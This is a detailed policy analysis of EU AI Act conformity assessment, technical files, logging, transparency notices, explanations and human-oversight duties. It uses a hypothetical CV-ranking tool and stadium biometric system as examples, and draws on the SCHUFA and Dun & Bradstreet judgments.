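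The standard on quality management was the first to be finished. CEN/CLC JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, wrote the draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), specifically for the Act. The draft completed its public enquiry, the stage for outside comments and a vote, in January 2026. It can help the CV vendor show that its company is well organised for the purposes of Article 17, but it creates no presumption that the ranking is accurate or that recruiters can oversee it.

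Another draft, prEN 18229-1, covers human oversight, logging and transparency. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported that in April it was still a confidential working draft that had not reached public enquiry, as were the drafts on risk management, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, data quality and bias. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual further vote. Their target was the last quarter of 2026, but the standard on human oversight was still unfinished in October.

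The CV vendor will assess itself whether or not the standards are ready. The maker of the stadium software can avoid a notified body only if there is a full set of them, and one standard on quality management is far from enough. If the others are not ready by December 2027, and the Commission has not issued common specifications in their place, every provider of a new biometric system will need one of the scarce notified bodies.

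Assessors may disagree with each other too. A planned standard, prEN 18285, would describe the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence needed for each requirement. VDE, a German technology association that also tests products, expects the standard to help notified bodies apply Annex VII consistently.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), this is a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. The duty applies even if only the existing customer will use the changed system.

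A new colour scheme for the CV tool would not normally count as a substantial modification, but replacing the underlying language model probably would if the vendor had not planned for it. The new model could rank people differently and make the old test results worthless. If the vendor starts marketing the tool for choosing which employees to dismiss, the intended purpose has changed and the vendor needs a new assessment, even if the software is identical. If the city makes a substantial modification itself, it becomes the provider and has to carry out the assessment.

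When a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. The vendor could document, for example, that the tool will adjust its weighting of skills every month within stated limits. AI agents are a harder case because they plan and carry out several steps with little human involvement and can change their behaviour while running. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This seems right, since its provider could not tell whether the system in use was still the one it had assessed.

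The assessment route determines who decides whether a change is substantial. Under Annex VII, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough or the system needs a new assessment. Under Annex VI, the provider decides alone and has an incentive to call a change minor.

### Whether the assessors are independent enough

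The CV vendor assesses its own product, while the maker of the stadium software normally chooses and pays its assessor. Jacobs and colleagues report that legal scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private assessors who have contracts with the companies they assess. An assessor known to be strict could lose clients to a more lenient one. The ban on conflicting consultancy and the duty to report refusals limit the worst conflicts of interest but do not remove this commercial pressure.

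Liability gives providers of medical devices good reason to be careful, but it is a much weaker incentive for vendors of recruitment tools. The CE marking does not protect providers from product liability claims, and Jacobs and colleagues advise them to consider the blind spots in the assessment procedures when they estimate that risk. However, the EU's product liability rules compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, and an applicant whom a recruitment tool wrongly ranked last has suffered none of these. The applicant could bring a discrimination claim, but normally against the employer. The vendor's main legal worry would be a fine, which it would face only if an authority checked the tool.

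Market surveillance is another argument for self-assessment, but a limited one, because authorities will examine only some of the systems on the market, often after a complaint. Rejected applicants rarely know how software ranked them, so they may not realize they have reason to complain. With so many countries late in setting up their authorities, a vendor in 2028 may reasonably expect that no authority will ever examine its system.

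The shortage of assessors is a better argument against requiring a certificate for every recruitment, education and credit tool. Providers of these tools would join the same queue as the makers of medical devices and biometric systems. Useful products could wait for months, and rushed assessments might be worth little. The fees would also burden small vendors most, because they have fewer sales to spread them over.

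These reasons for postponing outside assessment weaken as the number of assessors grows. Under Article 43(6) of the Act, the Commission can extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to the other areas of Annex III by delegated act, without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It could add the missing codes to Annex XIV in the same way. Recruitment would be a reasonable place to start, because liability does so little there to keep vendors careful.

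Adding assessors would not solve the problem that providers pay their own assessors, and might make it worse by giving providers more choice. One possible remedy is the arrangement in Article 75(1e), where the provider still pays but applies to the Commission, which gives the job to a notified body and can take it away again. The assessor then has less to gain from pleasing the provider. National authorities could assign assessors in the same way, but legislators would first have to change Annex VII, which lets providers choose their notified body.

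## Checking documents, logs, notices and explanations

The vendor of the CV-ranking tool has to describe it in a technical file, a set of instructions and an entry in a public database. Once the city starts using the tool, the software produces logs, and rejected applicants may ask for an explanation. All of this is called transparency, but a document that suits one reader can be useless to another. For example, an applicant can do little with a description of training data, and an inspector can't judge the tool's accuracy from a notice that the city uses AI.

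| Reader | Information | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities | Technical file and logs | From 2 December 2027 for the CV tool |
| Deployers | Instructions for use | From 2 December 2027 for the CV tool |
| The public | EU database | Probably from 2 December 2027 |
| Affected people | Notices and marks on AI-generated content | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Affected people | Explanation of a decision | Already under the GDPR for some decisions; under the AI Act, probably from 2 December 2027 |

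The 2026 amendments leave it unclear when the rules on the database (Articles 49 and 71) and on explanations (Article 86) start to apply. The European Parliament and Council postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and these rules are elsewhere in the Act. On a literal reading, they have applied since August 2026. But they depend on the classification rules in Article 6, which are in the postponed part, so the more natural reading is that they all start together.

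### The technical file

According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, a provider must have the technical documentation ready before a high-risk system goes on the market and must keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, starting with the system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives the rest of the list, which runs from design choices to the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

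An examiner can learn a good deal by comparing the parts of the file with each other.

| Part of the file | What to look for in the CV tool's file |
|---|---|
| Purpose and version | Whether the tests concern the version the city uses and the jobs it advertises |
| Design choices | What the tool rewards, such as a match with the vacancy or a resemblance to past recruits |
| Training data | Where the CVs came from, who labelled them and which groups are missing |
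| Test results | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, with dated and signed reports |
| Risk management | Whether each risk the vendor identified has a matching test or safeguard |
| Human oversight | Which features let a recruiter interpret a score and reject it |

Suppose the vendor markets the tool for all office jobs but tested it only on CVs from software engineers. The examiner could learn little from the test results about how the tool ranks accountants, even though each part of the file might look sound on its own. The dates on the test reports would also help the examiner tell whether the vendor wrote the file during development or put it together after the authority asked for it.

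The documentation is likely to have gaps. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites earlier research in which developers often regarded documentation as slow and optional. It also reports poor records of how data were labelled, especially when the data came from another company. The AI Act makes such records compulsory for high-risk systems, but a vendor cannot easily reconstruct in 2027 how a contractor labelled CVs in 2023. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guide to the technical file, with examples, that providers can use while they wait for the missing standards.

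### Automatic logs

The technical file describes the tool as the vendor built and tested it, while logs show what it did on a particular day. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use.

For remote biometric identification, such as the stadium software, the Act requires logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for recruitment, so an authority that finds a field missing from the CV tool's logs has to show why the vendor or the city needed it.

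An examiner can run a practical test by picking one rejected applicant and trying to reconstruct the case. This requires the CV as the tool received it, the job description, the tool's version and settings, and the applicant's score and place in the list. Running the CV again is a useful check but cannot replace the original record, because a tool built on a language model may give a slightly different score on a second run, even if nobody has changed it.

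The recruiter's response to the ranking is just as important to the outcome. Outside remote biometric identification, the Act does not expressly require logs to record such responses. If the logs end with the ranking, the authority cannot tell from them whether recruiters ever departed from it.

The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short for recruitment, because a hiring round may last several months and an applicant may only become suspicious after seeing who got the job. The city would be wise to keep the logs until the deadline for a discrimination claim has passed, if data protection law allows it.

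### Instructions for the deployer

The city will not normally see the whole technical file, so it depends on the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must cover the tool's purpose, its accuracy and how that is measured, known circumstances that could reduce it, and foreseeable uses that could create risks. They must also describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect and interpret the logs.

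An examiner should ask whether a recruiter could act on this information. A warning that "results may contain errors" would change nobody's behaviour. A more useful warning would be that the tool often misses qualifications from outside the EU, so recruiters should read those CVs themselves.

The duty to report accuracy for different groups is weaker for the instructions for use than for the technical file. Annex IV requires the file to state accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, while Article 13 requires the instructions to include performance figures for such groups only "when appropriate". It is hard to think of a good reason to leave these figures out for a recruitment system.

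Comparing the two documents also helps establish who is at fault. If the vendor's own tests revealed the problem with foreign qualifications and the instructions omit it, the vendor has withheld information the city needed. If the instructions included the warning and the recruiters ignored it, the authority should examine the city's conduct, because a deployer must use a high-risk system according to its instructions.

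### The EU database

The vendor must register itself and the CV tool in an EU database before selling the tool. Because the city is a public authority, it must also register its use of the tool and include a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment. A private employer that uses the same tool has no such duty. A job applicant could therefore find out from the database that the city uses the tool, but usually not whether a supermarket chain does.

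The provider's entry includes a short description of how the system works and what data it uses, the countries where it is available, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Anyone will be able to read the warnings meant for recruiters, but systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. Systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally. Some countries also keep their own registers of government algorithms.

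Providers that claim the exemption in Article 6(3) file a shorter entry that names the provider and the system, describes the intended purpose and identifies the condition the provider relies on. The 2026 amendments removed the short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available.

The European Parliament and Council justified the cut as a way to reduce costs, but also called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The saving looks small, since the provider must write down its full reasoning anyway, and the loss of information is greater. A trade union could see that a vendor regards its recruitment software as only a preparatory tool, but not why, or whether employers in the union's country can buy it. Before an authority asks for the full assessment, it needs a reason to pick that system out of the list.

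### Notices and marks since August 2026

Article 50 is the part of this framework that authorities can already enforce. It contains two duties for providers and two for deployers:

- Providers of systems that interact directly with people must design them to disclose that they are AI.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form that makes it detectable as artificial.
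- Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it.
- Deployers must disclose deep fakes, and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

Each duty has exceptions, mostly for law enforcement, obvious cases and minor editing. The CV tool falls outside the first duty because applicants never interact with it and recruiters see only its output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude such decision-support systems. Once the high-risk rules apply, applicants will be entitled to a separate notice under Article 26(11).

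If the vendor adds a chatbot that interviews applicants, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI by the start of each conversation. An examiner can check this by opening the chatbot as an applicant would. A sentence in the terms of use, or a notice behind several menus, is not enough. The duty applies even if staff can step in. The European Commission makes an exception only for answers that a person, acting as the applicant's main contact, has properly reviewed and sent.

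A deployer does not have to label an AI-generated article if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A superficial grammar check does not count as review, even if another AI system has already edited the article. To test a publisher's claim of human review, an authority will have to ask who reviewed the text and what they did.

Checking how AI-generated content is marked requires technical tests. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes two of the marking methods in use: C2PA, an industry standard for recording where content came from, and SynthID, Google's digital watermark. An examiner should test whether a mark survives cropping, compression and screenshots, because the law requires the method to be robust.

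The grace period for marking ended on 2 December and covered only systems on the market before 2 August 2026. It did not apply to the other three duties, so an older chatbot had to identify itself from August. Dates will still matter in investigations, because an unmarked image from October 2026 may be lawful if it came from an older system but would not be if it came from one launched in September.

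The transparency guidelines are not binding, but authorities will probably use them. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, postponed formal adoption until all translations were ready. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page described the text as adopted and offered it in 23 languages.

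A voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content gives companies a more detailed way to show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties. The Commission and the AI Board have judged it adequate. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 on 18 November. Of the 266, 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the signatories of the provider section. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, signed as a deployer.

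The first of those figures overstates how many companies have accepted the marking duty through the code, because firms that only sell marking tools or models may also sign. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Authorities will focus on whether a signatory has carried out the code's measures, and may treat those measures as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. Companies that have not signed should expect more requests for information, and the European Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the code's.

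### What a useful explanation contains

People learn from a notice that AI is involved, but someone who has lost a job or a contract will usually want to know why. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. According to a consumer-law blog post, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good.

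The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns CK, who used her right under Article 15 of the GDPR to request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The company told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand the score, but Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce that ruling because, in their view, the company had already told her enough.

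CK challenged the refusal, and the court hearing her case appointed an expert to determine what she should receive. This included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

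The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took a different approach in February 2025, ruling in *Automated credit assessment* that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm alone is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

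The company had also argued that a trade secret protected its method. The Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a national court, which weighs the person's rights against the company's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a general rule whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held that national law cannot do this.

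This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under the Court's earlier SCHUFA judgment, a score can count as such a decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily. A rejected applicant could therefore already use the GDPR against the city if recruiters simply followed the ranking, but would have a weaker case if the recruiters had exercised real judgement.

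Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for cases where a person makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output. If the decision significantly affects an applicant in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

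The Dun & Bradstreet judgment interprets the GDPR, so it does not settle what Article 86 requires. Courts will probably still consult it, since both laws call for a meaningful explanation. In CK's case, the duty to explain fell on the company that had calculated the score, whereas Article 86 places it on the city. This could cause trouble in practice, because the city can explain a ranking only as well as the vendor's instructions and logs allow.

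### Three faults in the CV tool's file

Suppose an authority examines the tool in 2028. The vendor has supplied every document on the list, and the city has answered a complaint from a rejected applicant aged 56.

**The accuracy figure has no breakdown by group.** According to the file, the tool agreed with a panel of experienced recruiters on 900 of 1,000 test CVs, an accuracy of 90%. The authority asks for the results by age. The tool agreed with the panel on 760 of the 800 applicants under 50 (95%), but on only 140 of the 200 older applicants (70%). The overall figure is correct, but it does not show that the error rate is six times as high for older applicants. The authority also needs to know whether the tool ranked these applicants too high or too low, since ranking an unsuitable applicant too high does not harm that applicant.

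Article 4a, which the 2026 amendments added, lets providers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The vendor must protect the sensitive data and delete them afterwards. This weakens the vendor's case if it replies that it cannot produce a similar breakdown for ethnicity or disability because data protection law restricts the use of such data.

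**The authority cannot reconstruct the decision from the logs.** They contain only a date, a vacancy number and the words "ranking completed". The vendor has updated the tool twice since then and cannot tell which version ranked the applicant. When the authority submits the CV again, the applicant comes 12th instead of 87th. The update may have corrected a fault, the first ranking may have used a badly scanned CV, or the competing applications may have been different. Without the original input, score and version, the authority cannot tell which explanation is correct.

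**The explanation lists factors but not their effect.** The city told the applicant that the tool considered experience, qualifications and skills, and gave them equal weight. Like CK, who received a similar explanation, she cannot tell from this what lowered her score. A better letter might give her a specific mistake to challenge. It could explain that the tool gave her 61 points, that recruiters interviewed everyone above 70, and that she would have scored 74 if the tool had counted her three years with a foreign employer.

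The city cannot write that letter because its logs don't show which version it used, and it needs to know the version to calculate the effect of the missing years. If it asks the language model for a reason instead, the model will probably produce a fluent one, but that reason may not be what determined the score. The authority can check by changing only the stated factor and running the CV again. If the score hardly moves, the explanation is wrong.

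### Whether a complete file shows that a system works

A complete file is evidence that the vendor ran certain tests and got certain results. It is much weaker evidence that the tool works in the city's personnel office, where the vacancies, applicants and recruiters may all differ from those in the tests. The vendor also chose what to measure and wrote up the results. In the example, the vendor could have filled in every required section even though older applicants were losing interviews.

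Verma and colleagues define auditability as a system's capacity to be independently and systematically evaluated against set standards. By that definition, even a model whose workings nobody can explain may be auditable, provided outsiders can access its data, logs and other relevant properties. Auditability also requires good documentation, and external auditors may need to interview the people who build and use the system.

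COMPAS is an American system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants later did, and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer answered that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true if the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. A file containing only the developer's preferred measure would have been accurate but would not have shown the disparity ProPublica found, which is a good reason for Annex IV to require providers to justify their choice of measures.

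Checking paperwork is still useful because an authority with few technical staff can read many files in the time it takes to test one system, and it can more easily prove that a test report is missing than that a ranking is biased. Written claims also give the authority something definite to test, and a vendor that promised 90% accuracy in its file cannot later say that it never meant the tool to be reliable.

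To test the claim, the authority needs a working copy of the tool and permission to submit CVs that differ in a single detail, such as the year of graduation. It will have powers to demand data and, under stricter conditions, source code. For older decisions, it also needs the version that was running at the time. The Act requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years but does not expressly require it to keep old versions of the software working. An authority investigating a rejection from two years earlier could therefore have the full documentation but no working copy of that version to test.

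## What the law requires of human oversight

The CV vendor's file must describe how recruiters can question a score and reject it. Examiners use two laws to help judge whether those arrangements are good enough. Article 14 of the AI Act governs the design of high-risk systems and will apply to the CV tool from 2 December 2027. It requires examiners to check whether people are able to oversee the tool. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that involve no real human judgement, so examiners also check whether a person really took part in a particular decision.

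### Article 14, clause by clause

The provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. An examiner therefore also assesses the recruiter's screen. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, updated to 27 July 2026, shows no amendments to the article.

Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. A provider therefore can't leave a known bias against older applicants in a recruitment tool and count on recruiters to correct it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, similarly treats a system that needs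 frequent human intervention to work properly as unfit for use until it is fixed.

Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The CV vendor might add a button that moves an applicant up the list, and tell the city to have recruiters read some of the low-ranked CVs. An examiner should be wary if the vendor has left nearly everything to the city, because instructions take the vendor almost no effort to write and the city may not have the staff to follow them.

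Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability | What it could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect malfunctions | The recruiter knows that the tool often misses foreign qualifications, and can see when it has misread a scanned CV |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The screen and the instructions warn against treating a high score as proof of suitability |
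| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that 61 points measures similarity to the vacancy, not a 61% chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can interview the applicant in 87th place |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | The city can halt a ranking and continue by hand without losing any applications |

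The clause on automation bias is unusual because it concerns a state of mind, which a vendor can encourage but not guarantee. A recruiter may know about the bias and still follow a wrong score, and only tests with real reviewers can show how often that happens. For recruitment, the power to override matters more than the stop button, because a faulty ranking tool usually harms applicants one at a time, which may not look like an emergency to anyone.

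### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as the stadium software. The club may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to a recital, one of them can be the person operating the system, and a record of both checks in the logs may be enough.

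An examiner should find out whether the second steward sees the first one's answer before giving their own. If so, the two names in the log may not represent two independent judgements.

The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself. The exception is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rule, since a false match by police can lead to an arrest, while one at a stadium usually means only that someone misses a game. Even where the exception applies, Article 26(10) bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects solely because software has found a person's face in recorded footage.

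### The city's duties

Under Article 26(2), deployers have their own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The city cannot meet this duty by naming its head of personnel as overseer if junior staff handle every application and never speak to her.

The city must also use the tool according to its instructions and monitor how it works. If the city has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The recruiters therefore need a way to report problems to someone who can suspend its use.

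Article 26 sets no minimum number of reviewers, hours of training or minutes per case. It also leaves the city free to organise its own staff. Until the standard on oversight is ready, providers can consult AESIA's guide to Article 14.

### In the loop, on the loop or in command

Writers on AI policy often describe oversight with three terms that do not appear in Article 14. "In the loop" and "on the loop" come from engineering and military debates about automated control, and Human Rights Watch used both in a 2012 report on autonomous weapons. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, called for a "human-in-command" approach to AI in 2017. Two years later, the Commission's expert group on AI defined all three in its ethics guidelines:

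- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The expert group thought this was often neither possible nor desirable.
- **Human on the loop:** a person can intervene during the design of the system and monitors its operation.
- **Human in command:** a person oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides when and how to use it, if at all.

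With the CV tool, a recruiter who approves every rejection is in the loop. A supervisor who watches the results of each hiring round and steps in when they look odd is on the loop. The city's management is in command if it can decide to fill a vacancy without the tool.

Article 14 draws on all three kinds of oversight. Its provisions on monitoring and stopping the system describe a human on the loop. The power not to use the system "in any particular situation" is close to the expert group's definition of being in command, and a recruiter who overrides a single score is acting in the loop. However, Article 14 requires people to take part in every decision only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, they need only be able to intervene. A vendor could therefore design a tool that rejects applicants by itself while a supervisor monitors it, and argue that it complies with Article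 14, but the city using it would still face the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The law firm Hogan Lovells' article *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented.

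These exceptions will rarely help the city. An applicant who wants the job is hardly free to refuse consent, and few laws authorise automated hiring. Europe's data protection authorities accept in joint guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist before it can offer anyone a contract. A city with 400 applications for an office job has a much weaker case, because its staff could read them.

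The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change Article 22. But in November 2025 the Commission separately proposed wording that would allow an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. This change would remove the simplest argument against the city. An examiner should check whether the Parliament and the Council have adopted the proposal, because this analysis follows the original wording.

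The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a decision can be based "solely" on automated processing even if a person makes the final choice (SCHUFA, C-634/21). This limits how far an organisation can avoid the rule by having an employee sign every decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

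The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The agency would know, but could argue that it had not made a decision.

The CV tool's ranking may therefore be the legally relevant decision even if a recruiter signs the rejection letter. The Court set no threshold for how often people must follow a score to count as relying on it strongly. If recruiters interviewed exactly the top 20 in every round, that would be good evidence of strong reliance but not proof, since recruiters who had read every CV might have picked the same people. An examiner has to find out what checks, if any, the recruiters made before they agreed with the tool.

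### How data protection authorities judge human intervention

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document that the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) finalised later that year, gives the most detailed account of what to look for. People reviewing an algorithm's output should be able to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm does not use. In one of the document's examples, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a manager notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. A recruiter who sees only the CV tool's score could not make that kind of correction.

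Reviewers also need a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results, enough time, and freedom to disagree without punishment. The document cites an Austrian court that required an organisation to train its staff not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

In *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to a letter, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied its guidance to the Dutch tax administration. The authority considers human intervention meaningful if a person's assessment, not the computer's, determines the consequences. The tax administration used more than 100 tools to select cases for attention and reported human intervention for over three quarters of them. The authority did not accept this as sufficient and told the administration to examine whether the intervention was meaningful. It also warned that time pressure or an unclear system could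 turn a reviewed decision into a solely automated one.

Formal authority to override an algorithm can have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned some of them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that the advisers had excessive workloads and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

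The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The overseer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risks for the people affected. Recruiters whose bonuses depend on filling posts quickly could meet the first three conditions and still have little reason to reconsider a low-ranked applicant. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS recommends a presumption of automation, under which the organisation treats the system as if it acted on its own and organises oversight accordingly.

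This presumption resembles the SCHUFA ruling, but it is advice about good practice, and the EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight. The amount of detail authorities have had to add in guidance supports her view.

Each law can cover a failure that the other does not. If the vendor provides an excellent screen but the recruiters approve every ranking without looking, the city may breach Article 22 even though the tool satisfies Article 14. If the screen is useless but the recruiters ignore it and read every CV, they are making real decisions, but the tool still fails Article 14.

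### An examiner's list for the CV tool

The legal requirements and the guidance lead to six questions about the city's recruiters.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the ranking? | Job descriptions and recruitment experience | Temporary staff who have never hired anyone |
| What information do they have? | A demonstration by a recruiter on the normal screen | The score comes first and the full CV is several clicks away |
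| How much time do they have? | Daily targets, time stamps and other duties | Targets that nobody could meet while reading the CVs |
| What training have they had? | Course material, including known failures of the tool | A course that presents the tool as more objective than people |
| Can they disagree? | Written authority to override and halt the tool, and private interviews with recruiters | An override needs a manager's approval, but accepting the ranking does not |
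| What record remains? | The score, the recruiter's decision and the reasons | Only overrides leave a trace |

The EDPS checklist suggests more specific safeguards, including a maximum workload for each shift, a right to halt the whole system without reprisal, and independent review by more than one person for high-impact decisions. It also recommends sampling the logs, for example 10% of them, with both positive and negative outcomes. In a round with 400 applicants, a 10% sample would be 40 records. If all 40 concerned people who got an interview, the examiner would learn nothing about those the tool had ranked low.

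The EDPS did not design the checklist as a formal test of compliance. A city does not break the law simply by having no fixed workload limit, but it should be able to explain how it keeps the work manageable.

The EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse every override, but the Polish advisers were reluctant to make changes because the system recorded them. The city could reduce this problem by asking recruiters for a short reason whether they accept or reject the ranking, so that disagreeing takes no more effort and attracts no more attention than agreeing. It should also tell recruiters that it will not punish them for a reasonable override that turns out badly.

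The override rate is a useful starting point, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests, but no single rate is correct. If recruiters change 1% of the rankings, the tool may be very good, or the recruiters may not be reading the files. The examiner has to look at individual cases to find out which.

### A recruiter with 20 seconds per file

At 20 seconds per file, a recruiter gets through 180 applications an hour. Neither law sets a minimum time, and the Dutch authority says there is no ideal time because it depends on the decision. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that an applicant for a driver's job has a licence, but it is hardly enough to read a CV, compare it with the vacancy and decide whether the tool's assessment is wrong.

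The examiner should first check whether the figure is an average. A recruiter who spends 5 seconds on each of 90 files and 155 seconds on each of the other 10 also averages 20 seconds. That might be sensible if the 10 were the doubtful cases. If they were the 10 with the highest scores, the tool had in effect already rejected the other 90.

The vendor may not be at fault under Article 14, since its screen lets recruiters override the ranking. The city is in a weaker position under Article 26(2). That provision does not mention time, but authority and training are of little use to someone who has no chance to apply them, and an examiner could reasonably treat time as part of the "necessary support". The city also probably relies on the tool so heavily that the decisions count as solely automated under the GDPR, which is already unlawful if no exception applies.

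### A tool that only hides low-ranked applicants

Suppose the vendor removes the scores and has the tool show recruiters the 50 best matches out of 400 applications, in random order. The recruiters read all 50 carefully and choose whom to interview. The vendor says that people make every decision and that the software rejects nobody.

This is true of the 50 applicants recruiters see, but no person considers the other 350, and hiding them has the same effect as rejecting them. Article 22 protects each individual, so careful review of other applicants does not help someone whose application recruiters never see. If the vendor replies that recruiters can open the full list at any time, the logs should show how often they do, and the option makes no difference if they never use it.

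Reading a random sample of the hidden applications would help the city discover whether the tool is making mistakes. The Dutch authority similarly recommends mixing randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm has selected. But if recruiters read 35 of the 350, no person has assessed the other 315. Sampling may be a good oversight measure under Article 14, because it lets the city monitor the tool, but it does not solve the problem under Article 22. For a vacancy with 400 applicants, the safest solution is for a person to look at every application before the city rejects it.

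### An agent that acts hundreds of times between checks

An AI agent could take over most of the hiring process. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen and rank CVs, schedule interviews, draft emails and conduct first interviews by chat. They note that Article 22 is relevant to these agents too. As of early 2026, the AI Office had not published any guidance specifically on agents.

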